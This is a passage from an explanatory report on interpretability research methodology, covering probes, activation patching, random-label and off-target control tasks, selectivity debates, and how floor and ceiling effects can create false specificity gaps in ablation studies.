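# Independence of control tasks in evaluating mechanistic interpretability claims

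## What a mechanistic claim is and what a control is for

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, so researchers have to infer the explanation from experiments. They usually arrive at a mechanistic claim, which is a statement that particular internal parts of a model carry out a particular behaviour. The evidence is a measured effect of those parts, which means little without a control, a comparison in which the effect should be absent or smaller if the claim is true.

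The researcher who makes a claim usually also builds the control. This is convenient and often hard to avoid, but that person's expectations can then shape both the claim and the control. The question of independence is how much this matters and how much controls from other sources help. Many of the relevant papers from 2026 are preprints that have not been peer reviewed and report experiments on small models.

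Only the experimental sense of "control" matters for judging mechanistic claims, but in AI safety the word also refers to keeping an AI system's behaviour within bounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses both senses: it discusses methods for controlling what a model does, and it recommends testing an explanation on "control behaviours", which are experimental comparisons. Controls belong to the last of the three steps into which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the description is right.

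### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez and colleagues describe the vector at each token position as a shared channel, the residual stream, from which every part reads and to which every part adds its output. For layer $\ell$,

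$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after that layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in.

The attention term comes from several parallel attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, forms a weighted mixture of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Researchers record or alter activations, the values that heads, neurons and blocks produce on a particular input. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

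Because the heads' outputs are added together, we can talk about one head's contribution, but this does not mean that each head has only one function. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so finding that a head is active during a task does not show that it is specific to that task.

Induction heads, which copy from earlier text, are a convenient example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token last time and raises that token's logit. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". In the simplest arrangement, a head in an earlier layer writes into each position which token came just before it, and the induction head uses this to find the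 right place. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) makes clear that these are ordinary heads that acquire the behaviour in training. Researchers therefore have to find them, since nothing in the architecture distinguishes them from other heads.

Now take an invented case. A researcher studies a small language model and announces that six heads in its middle layers perform copying.

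### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, without changing the model, to predict some property of the input. Here the probe might use the outputs of the six heads to predict whether the current token has already occurred in the text.

The other tools intervene. Ablation overwrites a part's activations with zeros, or with their average over many texts, and the researcher looks for damage. Activation patching overwrites them with activations from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a recipe, which for the copying case would run like this:

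1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The cat sat. The cat" and "The cat ran. The cat".
2. Run the model on the "sat" prompt and save the activations of the six heads.
3. Run it on the "ran" prompt, writing the saved activations over the ones the six heads would have produced.
4. Compare the logits for "sat" and "ran" with those from an ordinary run on the "ran" prompt.

If "sat" gains on "ran", the six heads carried information about which word to repeat. In symbols, let $M$ be the chosen score, here the logit of "ran" minus the logit of "sat". The effect of replacing the activations of the parts $S$ on input $x$ is

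$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde h_S$ stands for the activations that the researcher writes in.

The choice of prompts determines which heads the test can detect. Both prompts above are in English, so a head that tracks the language of the text would show no effect, but it would stand out if an English prompt were paired with its French translation. Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish two directions of patching. Patching altered activations into a normal run tests whether the parts are necessary for the behaviour, while patching normal activations into an altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If a spare head takes over whenever one of the six fails, ablating that one changes little, even though the model normally relies on it.

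A steering direction is a vector $v$ that the researcher adds to the residual stream, turning $h$ into $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to obtain $v$ is to average the activations over each of two sets of texts (say, texts that repeat themselves and texts that don't) and subtract one average from the other. A circuit is more a way of stating the result than a tool. It is a map of the parts behind a behaviour and the connections along which information flows between them. An induction head and the earlier head that feeds it form a small circuit.

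### Four claims that sound alike

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, summarizes the main difficulty as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". These are four separate claims about the six heads, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that information about copying is present in the heads. The probe supports this claim because it can predict from the heads' activations whether the current token is a repeat. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a correlation. In the paper's example, a probe that predicts a model's refusals from one layer shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Likewise, the six heads may contain information about repetition that no later part of the model uses.

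Another claim is that the six heads are important. The researcher scores every head, often with a quick mathematical estimate of the effect of replacing its activations, and the six score highest. But they might score highest on any text, because some heads matter for producing fluent language of any kind.

The claim that changing the heads changes the output rests on an intervention, so Joshi and colleagues rank it above a correlation. They limit it to the edits and prompts that the researcher tried. Activations from another run can also disturb a model regardless of what information they carry.

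The strongest claim is that the model uses these heads specifically for copying. To support it, the change in output has to depend on the text the activations come from. Activations from "The cat slept. The cat" should push the output towards "slept", while activations from a text with nothing to repeat should not push it towards any particular word. Performance on tasks that need no copying should also stay mostly unchanged. Eftekharizadeh asks whether a model uses a certain piece of information, not whether a part serves a certain task, but both questions depend on specificity. Barez and colleagues list specificity, along with necessity and sufficiency, as something a causal explanation has to show.

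Joshi and colleagues complain that papers often use correlational evidence to make interventional claims, or even stronger ones. This is easy to do because "these heads perform copying" can be shorthand for any of the four claims. Only the strongest one means that the heads carry out the behaviour, and it also depends most on the choice of control.

### What a control replaces

A control keeps most of an experiment the same and replaces one part. Grouping controls by the part they replace shows which rival explanation each can rule out.

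| What the control replaces | In the copying case | Rival explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | Train the same probe on the same activations, with an arbitrary label for each word | The probe can learn any labelling, whatever the heads compute |
| The task | Ablate the six heads and test subject–verb agreement | The heads matter for language in general |
| The components | Ablate six other heads from the same layers | Losing any six heads does this much damage |
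| The direction | Add a random vector of the same length | Any push of that size changes the output |
| The trained model | Repeat the analysis on a copy with random weights | The result comes from the architecture or the inputs, not from anything the model learned |

A random-label control task is a comparison that uses real inputs and arbitrary labels. Barez and colleagues credit it to Hewitt and Liang, who proposed it for probes in 2019 along with selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random-label task. The control also works for steering directions, which can be refitted by the same procedure with scrambled labels. Eftekharizadeh regards this as stricter than using a random vector. A random vector shows what a typical direction would do, whereas the refitted direction shows what the fitting procedure produces by itself.

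Replacing the task gives an off-target control task, which is another real task that the claimed mechanism should not serve. The researcher has a lot of freedom in choosing it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by their meaning. So a researcher who claims that the six heads copy tokens verbatim could use copying nonsense strings as the target task and word-by-word translation as the off-target task. Translation is much more similar to the target task than subject–verb agreement is. Suppose, with made-up figures, that ablating the six heads lowers the model's accuracy by 40 points on nonsense strings, 30 on translation and 10 on agreement. The specificity gap, meaning the effect on the target task minus the effect in the control comparison, is 30 points with agreement as the control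 and 10 points with translation.

Barez and colleagues express specificity as a ratio instead. They divide the size of the average effect on the target behaviour by the total of the effects on the target and on every control behaviour:

$$\frac{|s_{\text{target}}|}{|s_{\text{target}}| + |s_{\text{control 1}}| + |s_{\text{control 2}}| + \cdots}$$

With the same figures, the ratio is 0.8 if agreement is the only control and about 0.57 if translation is the only control. Whoever runs the test chooses which control behaviours enter the total, because the formula doesn't specify them. Either score also requires the model to do well enough on the off-target task that its accuracy could fall.

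Eftekharizadeh asks for replacement components of the same kind and from the same layer as the originals, with similar general importance, because any set of heads would look special compared with six that do nothing. The results from many such replacement sets form a null, the range to expect if the claimed mechanism plays no part. Replacement directions need to match in more than length. Erasing a direction removes only the part of the activation that lies along it, which can be large for one vector and tiny for another of the same length. A network with random weights, used as a control, still carries some information about its input, because its activations differ according to which tokens went in.

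All of these are negative controls, where the researcher hopes to see little effect. A positive control is a case with a known effect, which shows whether the test can detect one. For the six heads, it might be a toy model that someone built to copy through heads they chose. Without a positive control, a finding that ablation left some task unharmed could just mean that the test was not sensitive enough to detect the harm.

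### Three senses of independence

Any of these controls can be made by the people making the claim or by someone else. A control can be "independent" in at least three senses, based on who made it, when they finalized it, and whether anyone knew beforehand what result it should give. No established standard in interpretability seems to name these senses separately, so the division here is this report's own reasoning.

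An independent control, in the narrow sense, is one created by people unconnected with the claim under test, or for an unconnected purpose. Even in good faith, someone convinced that six heads perform copying will tend to think of off-target tasks that obviously don't involve copying, and the claim is least likely to fail on those tasks.

Researchers fix a control in advance by writing it down and locking it before they see the results that decide the claim. Eftekharizadeh developed the measuring methods on one part of the data, froze the remaining choices on a second part, and analysed the test part once, with the controls and decision rules already in place. Fixing a control in advance does not restrict who designs it. A control's provenance consists of who made it, when, and for what purpose.

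The expected result is the easiest part of a control to forget. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives that generative AI produces in science, describes how negative controls go wrong. Sometimes researchers can't remove the factor of interest without changing something else. Sometimes stray cues leak into a badly designed comparison, and the effect appears where it should be absent. Positive controls can also fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ablates a direction that should harm a model's prediction of one concept, and checks that this harms that prediction more than the model's other predictions. It uses the control only in models and layers where this check rarely fails.

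A control can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other two. Suppose the researcher with the six heads borrows a grammar test that linguists published years ago. The test's origin is independent of her claim, but she tried eight such tests, kept the one whose score dropped least under the ablation, and never measured how the intact model performs on it. A colleague writes his own off-target task and deposits it with a third party before running anything. The timing is right, but the claim and the control have the same author, and he doesn't know what score to expect. Another colleague does know what to expect, because she has measured the intact model's score on her own task and how much ablating random heads changes it, but she designed the task after seeing which abilities were unaffected by ablating the six heads.

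## Random-label control tasks and the dispute over what they measure

An experiment published in 2022 contradicted an argument about random-label control tasks that probing studies relied on from 2019 onwards. The argument was that the model cannot have learned arbitrary labels, so any accuracy above guessing has to come from the probe. This made the random-label task look like the one control whose result a researcher could predict without measuring anything. The controls that researchers use under the same name in 2026 often measure something else.

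### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know what a high probe accuracy means. Suppose a probe learns from labelled examples to tag parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) and does it well. The activations may contain grammatical information. But they may also just identify the word, in which case the probe could have stored the usual tag for each word and ignored everything else. To find out how much a probe can store, Hewitt and Liang built a task with no grammar in it:

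1. List every distinct word in the corpus and draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags for it at random. Common tags come up more often, as they do in real text.
2. Relabel the corpus so that each occurrence of a word carries that word's random tag, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract to get the probe's selectivity:

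$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real labels}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random labels}}$$

In the invented example "I love true love", the real tags are pronoun, verb, adjective, noun. If the random draw assigns "adjective" to "I", "adverb" to "love" and "noun" to "true", the control tags are adjective, adverb, noun, adverb. A probe that predicts them correctly must have learned from the training text that "love" goes with "adverb", because nothing in English connects the two.

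By design, a word keeps the same random tag everywhere, so a probe can apply what it learned in training to new sentences. If each occurrence got a fresh random tag, even the most powerful probe could only guess on new text. With one tag per word, the best possible score is the share of occurrences whose word also appeared in the training text, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of grammatically annotated English. They compared linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, with MLP probes, which add a hidden layer of neurons.

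| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real tags, but on random tags the large MLP scores more than 21 points higher than the linear probe. The large MLP can evidently store a tag for most words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons helped a lot and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and was the most popular way of limiting a probe, mostly didn't help.

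Selectivity is harder to interpret on a second task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. For the control, every distinct word got one of three arbitrary rules: choose the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last. The large MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. An amount of syntactic information can't be negative, so selectivity doesn't directly measure how much ELMo contains. Learning which of three rules goes with each word may be easier than parsing, and subtracting the control score mixes that difference in difficulty with whatever the activations contribute.

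Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the raw words, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use a memorized tag. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in their figures shows that the same kind of linear probe scored about 71% on random tags with the first layer, 65% with the second, and 76% with an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. The control score therefore changed with the activations while the probe's design stayed the same. This is consistent with their explanation, but seems to conflict with the paper's statement that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself".

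### The objection to penalizing memory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need a baseline but thought random labels were a bad one. They objected that giving each word a fixed tag removes ambiguity. To tag "I love true love" correctly, a probe has to use the context, because "love" is first a verb and then a noun. The random tags never require this. The result is a simpler kind of task that doesn't resemble natural language, and the best way to solve it is with a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training or, for a new word, the most common tag.

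Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to do this, because knowing a language includes knowing many facts about individual words.

They also disagreed about what a probe is for. They defined probing as an estimate of mutual information, meaning how much the activations $R$ reduce our uncertainty about the tag $T$:

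$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty in bits before looking at the activations, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A real probe is never perfect, so it leaves at least $H(T\mid R)$ of uncertainty on average, usually more. Any probe thus gives a lower limit on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. On this definition, a probe can't be too accurate, and restricting it only makes the estimate worse.

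Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP probe often tagged words such as "Systems" in company names as plural proper nouns, although the corpus labels them as singular. They suspected that the probe was creating this distinction itself by combining two separate clues, the final "s" and the fact that the word is a name. That would make it a less faithful guide to what ELMo represents. Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same error, arguing that more powerful probes are less likely to mislead because they make fewer mistakes overall. Neither argument settles the dispute, because nobody had independently established what ELMo represents about company names.

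In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions. The labels stay real and the probe's input changes. A control function $c$ discards part of the activations, and the researcher measures how much more the full activations reveal about the tag:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R)$$

They called $\mathcal{G}$ the gain. Their control functions replace each word's activations with a fixed vector for that word, which keeps the word's identity but removes the context. The rival explanation is that the word alone is enough to predict the tag. A random-label control task doesn't address this directly, since it tests whether the probe can memorize arbitrary pairs of words and labels.

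Pimentel and colleagues tested a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer, in eleven languages. One control function used fastText vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text for general use. In English, total uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits and the probe on fastText left 0.39, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, about 4% of the total. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText only 0.23, so the gain was negative. Perfect probes could not produce a negative gain, because a control function can discard information but cannot add it. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to the finite training data, which left the two probes short of their ideal scores by different amounts. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in five of the eleven languages. On labelling grammatical relations, which depends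 more on context, it did better in all eleven, but by at most about 12%.

The choice of control function had a large effect. BERT's gain in Turkish was −4% over fastText, but +17% when the probe had to learn its own vector for each word from scratch. BERT beat this second control in every language. FastText is the more independent baseline in provenance, because its developers had no stake in whether BERT encodes syntax, and it was also harder to beat. A researcher who reported only the easier baseline could have claimed a clear success for BERT in Turkish.

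Pimentel and colleagues admitted that control functions don't solve the underlying problem either. BERT almost certainly gives different activations for any two different sentences, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would teach us about the language rather than the model. Models can differ, however, in how easily a limited probe can extract that information. Pimentel and colleagues urged others to define ease of extraction properly but did not attempt it themselves.

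For mechanistic claims, I think the admission about perfect probes is the important part of this dispute. If nearly any representation contains the information, we learn very little from a claim that it is present, and the claim becomes more informative only with some limit on the probe. Selectivity was a crude attempt to set that limit, as the objection to lookup tables shows, but it is better than using accuracy with no limit at all.

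### What happened when someone tested the assumption

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, came across the problem while testing a different kind of probe. They gave a language model the sentence and the word in question and had it predict the tag as its next token, instead of training a classifier on the activations. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the input. They expected this method to learn little by itself, and they compared it with an MLP probe and a linear probe on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer.

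They checked that expectation in two ways. First, they ran all three probes on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, where a good probe should do badly because the model has learned nothing. Second, they used Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns a random tag to each distinct word. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
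|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two checks gave conflicting results. On the untrained model, prompting barely beat always answering with the most common tag, which scores 12.58%, while the other two probes did far better. By that measure, prompting learns the least by itself. But it had the highest control-task score of the three, 74.48%, and therefore the lowest selectivity.

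Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can contribute to accuracy on random labels. If that were true, replacing the model's weights with random ones should not change the control score. When they ran the control on the untrained model, the score fell by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

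The pairing of "love" with "adverb" is arbitrary, but a probe can only use it if the current word can be identified as "love" from the activations. Training can make words easier or harder to identify, and the control score changes accordingly. Randomizing the labels removes any meaningful relation between a word and its tag, but doesn't remove information about the word from the activations.

Subtracting the control score can even turn evidence for a claim into evidence against it. In the invented case of the six heads that supposedly copy text, the researcher could give every word an arbitrary label and train a probe on the heads' outputs to predict the label of the word they are about to copy. Heads that really copy have to carry the identity of that word, so the probe should do well. Her claim therefore predicts a high control score, but subtracting that score would count against the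 claim.

The test on an untrained model may not show how much a prefix can learn by itself, because a prefix works only through the model's layers and scrambling them may disable it. Li and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the low scores, and pointed out that the prefix still has trainable parameters and seems to learn the most common tag. Their experiment is strong evidence that the control score depends on the model, but much weaker evidence that prompting is the most selective method. It covered one small model in English, and the control used only part-of-speech tags.

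The original argument for random labels included a prediction of the control's result, based on how the labels were made. Checking this prediction took one extra run per probe, on a model with random weights.

### From probes to interventions

The same worry applies to interventions when a researcher has to search for what to intervene on. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared several methods of finding a direction in a model's activations that controls a grammatical choice. Its benchmark has 29 tasks made of paired sentences. For instance, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

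To test a direction $a$, they run the model on a base sentence $b$ and replace the part of its activations along $a$ with the corresponding part from a source sentence $s$:

$$f^*(b,s) = f(b) + \big(f(s)\cdot a - f(b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

Here $f$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer and position. The effect is the change in the log odds between the two continuations. Zero means the swap did nothing, and a large positive number means it pushed the model from "is" towards "are".

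The methods find $a$ in different ways. A linear probe learns to distinguish the two kinds of sentence by their activations, without access to the model's output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead adjusts $a$ until the swap produces the desired output as strongly as possible. Because DAS is trained to maximize the effect that the test measures, a large effect could mean that it found a connection the model uses, or that it was flexible enough to create one. Arora and colleagues cite a 2023 result that made the second possibility a concern. Wu and colleagues found that a variant of DAS had substantial effects even in a randomly initialized model, which should have no mechanism to find. The variant also had substantial effects when the output labels were irrelevant to the task.

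To allow for this, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct continuations with arbitrary words. If the original task is to choose between "he" and "she", DAS in the control task searches for a direction that switches the output between "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the effect on the real continuations minus the effect on the arbitrary ones.

The control changed the ranking of DAS and the linear probe in the larger models, where the probe's direction was more selective. In Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, DAS had the larger average effect (10.74 against 3.66), but the probe had the higher selectivity (4.24 against 3.34). In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, DAS led on both measures (1.84 against 1.38 on selectivity). Arora and colleagues concluded that much of the advantage of DAS comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. They also found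 that DAS produced an effect in Pythia-1b before the model was trained, as Wu and colleagues' result would suggest.

This control is narrower than the one for probes because the sentences stay in their original two groups. All the sentences that called for "he" now call for "dog". The control addresses the rival explanation that DAS can attach any pair of outputs to a distinction, but not whether the model makes that distinction in the first place. If the model does make it, DAS can attach "dog" and "give" to it. Here too, the control score probably depends on the model as well as the method. Scrambled labels for steering directions rest on similar reasoning, as do random baselines for sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many candidate features.

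### Position and trajectory controls in 2026

The 2019 control is still standard advice. Barez and colleagues present it as the baseline for probes and take high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Li and colleagues' experiment makes this look too confident, since a low control score can also occur when the word is hard to identify from the activations. Some researchers have recently adapted the control to the specific shortcut they are worried about.

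In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), that shortcut is a token's position in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas patched the activations from each token, one position at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the patched run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, then trained linear probes to predict the label. They scored the probes by the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering case above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance. Across 25 tasks, the mean score was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

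Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by working out how far along the chain it is and predicting the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls against this:

- The origin control gives every position in the chain one fixed random label. It is the 2019 control with positions in place of words, and a probe can solve it only by recovering the position.
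- The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, and a probe can exploit nothing else.

The probes averaged 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen on the origin control, so they could recover position to some extent. They averaged 0.552 and 0.532 on the within-position control. The real probes beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of model and task. The smallest margin was 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causal judgement, and that probe did slightly worse than its origin control. The control probes reused the regularization strength selected for the real labels. Tuning them separately might have raised their scores a little and narrowed the margins.

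Position is therefore a poor explanation for most of these results, but question difficulty could still explain them. Some questions have many recovering activations and others have few. Shuffling labels between questions removes this pattern from the control, so a probe that recognized easy questions would beat the control without distinguishing good from bad moments within a chain. Testing on new questions, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did, doesn't rule this out, because a probe can learn what easy questions look like in general.

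*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) deals with a similar problem in AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Its probes predict from an agent's activations whether a run will fail. The paper scores them within each task, so a probe cannot improve its score by recognizing hard tasks. It also checks the probing pipeline with shuffled labels, random noise in place of the activations, and a positive control, which is a feature that encodes the outcome.

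*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses labels that form a connected series. Its small models read a sequence and track a running quantity, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or how many brackets are open. The number of open brackets can only go up or down by one at each step, and it tends to follow a similar course in every sequence, so a probe can partly predict it from position alone. Jiang shuffled whole trajectories, giving each sequence the complete series of labels from another, because shuffling individual labels would have destroyed both patterns.

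Across ten shuffles and three trained copies of each model, mean control accuracy on the bracket task stayed between 0.2415 and 0.2432. Predicting from position alone gives 0.2423, and guessing evenly among the 11 possible depths would give about 0.09. The real probes reached 1.000. On the odd-or-even task, the controls stayed within 0.002 of the 0.5 baseline, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. Reliance on position or on the typical shape of a trajectory can't explain gaps this large.

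Jiang calls this selectivity, following Hewitt and Liang, but it measures something different. In the 2019 control, each word keeps its label, so a probe that memorizes the labels well also scores well on new text. After a trajectory shuffle, the labels of a new sequence have no connection to its contents, so memorizing more doesn't help. A control score at the baseline therefore shows that position predicts little about the labels and that the test data haven't leaked into training, but not that the probe is too weak to learn the task by itself.

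Shuffling the labels also removes every shortcut that depends on the input. In another of Jiang's experiments, the probe had to identify which of two types the most recent unclosed bracket was. Baselines given only the current token or only the position scored about 0.50, but one given the count of each symbol so far scored 0.75. A shuffled-label control would not have revealed this shortcut, because shuffling breaks the link between the counts and the labels as well as the link the probe is supposed to find. Jiang found the shortcut by testing it directly, then built a set of examples in which the counts were useless. On that set, a probe on the third layer of a transformer trained to predict the bracket type still scored 0.961, while the same probe on a transformer trained to predict only the number of open brackets scored 0.543.

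*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) avoids the dependence on the model that Li and colleagues found. The models in this study learn to predict how a physical environment will change, and the probes try to recover quantities such as the environment's physical state from their activations. The control probe never receives those activations. Its input is the true physical state, its targets are shuffled, and the study trains it once for each environment and quantity. Every model is then scored against the same control error:

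$$\epsilon = 100 \times \frac{\text{error of the probe on the model}}{\text{error of the shared control probe}}$$

A value below 100% means that the probe on the model does better than the control. Because the denominator is the same for all models, nobody can make one look better by giving it a weaker control. However, the control no longer measures how well the probe can learn arbitrary labels from a particular model's activations, which was Hewitt and Liang's original question.

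## Control tasks with no established baseline

An off-target control task has real answers, so a model may be good or bad at it before the intervention. A researcher who writes such a task to test one claim may skip measuring this baseline and report only how far the score fell. But the size of the fall depends on the starting score, and some starting scores can make an intervention that harms everything look as if it harms only one thing.

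The usual evidence is the specificity gap, with the off-target task as the comparison:

$$G = (A_{\text{target}} - A'_{\text{target}}) - (A_{\text{control}} - A'_{\text{control}})$$

$A$ is the intact model's score and $A'$ is its score after the intervention. A large gap $G$ can result from specialized parts or from anything else that keeps the control score from falling, but researchers readily take it as proof of specialized parts. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment in which ablating heads associated with countries lowered accuracy on geography questions but not on other categories, and concludes that the specialization reflects "genuine causal structure". That may be right, but the gap alone doesn't establish it.

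### A gap without specificity

Suppose an intervention does completely general damage, lowering the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every question of every task. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. Lowering the log-odds by 1 therefore divides the odds by about 2.72. At 75% accuracy, the odds fall from 3 to about 1.1, which lowers accuracy to 52.5%.

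| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop (points) | Apparent specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 75.0 | 52.5 | 22.5 | |
| Control that the model nearly always solves | 99.0 | 97.3 | 1.7 | about 21 |
| Control that the model almost never solves | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | about 22 |
| Control as hard as the target | 75.0 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 0 |

The researcher would report a gap of 21 to 22 points with the very easy or the very hard control, even though there is no specificity. A small disturbance $\delta$ in log-odds lowers the accuracy of a task at accuracy $p$ by roughly $\delta\,p(1-p)$, so a task at 75% is about 19 times as sensitive as a task at 99% or 1%.

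The control at 1% has a floor effect because its score has almost no room to fall. On multiple-choice tests the floor is the guessing rate, so a score of 27% on a control with four options can fall only two points before it reaches chance. The control at 99% has plenty of room to fall, but it has a ceiling effect because the model is so far from error on most questions that losing some confidence rarely changes its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn more generally that a part of a model can contribute substantially and still look unimportant if removing it doesn't push any answer across the threshold between right and wrong.

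Ceiling scores also make it hard to choose which heads to study. *RealControlBench* (2026) examined a steering method that picks the 48 heads whose activations best distinguish two kinds of example. In Qwen3-8B, the median head scored 100% on the 40 validation examples, so hundreds of heads tied for the 48 places. On one task, 650 heads had perfect scores, yet steering through the selected heads succeeded 0.0% of the time.

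### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists met this problem when they compared patients with healthy people on two tests. Chapman and Chapman, in *Psychological Bulletin*, judged that artefacts made the findings of most such studies hard to interpret. Patients often do worse at everything, and the more reliable test will show the larger deficit even if both measure the same general weakness. In *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, Baron and Treiman (1980) gave a similar warning about designs that pair an experimental task with a control task. An ablation study has the same design, with the damaged model in place of the patients.

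Chapman and Chapman recommended using only healthy people to match the two tests on reliability, on the distribution of scores, and on the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of item difficulty. For a language model, the equivalent is to match the tasks on the intact model before ablating anything. Matching only the average score is not enough. Suppose the control averages 75% because the model has a 99% chance of solving each of three quarters of the questions and a 3% chance of solving each of the rest. The same general disturbance would lower the control score by only 1.7 points, and the false gap of about 21 points would return.

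Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why a difference between two drops can disappear or reverse when we express the same results on another scale. In a memory experiment, the chance of a correct response reflects some underlying quantity, such as the quality of the stored information, but we usually don't know the curve that connects the two. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrated this with a 100-kilometre drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h. They found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the issue 33 years after Loftus raised it.

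The false gap in the invented example is removable in this sense, because both tasks lose exactly 1 on the log-odds scale. Loftus showed that some differences remain under any order-preserving change of scale, including those where the two conditions start at the same score and end at different ones. This is a strong reason to use a control with the same baseline as the target. The argument assumes that the same curve connects ability to score on both tasks, which is more plausible if their formats are similar.

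### Format, length and answer type

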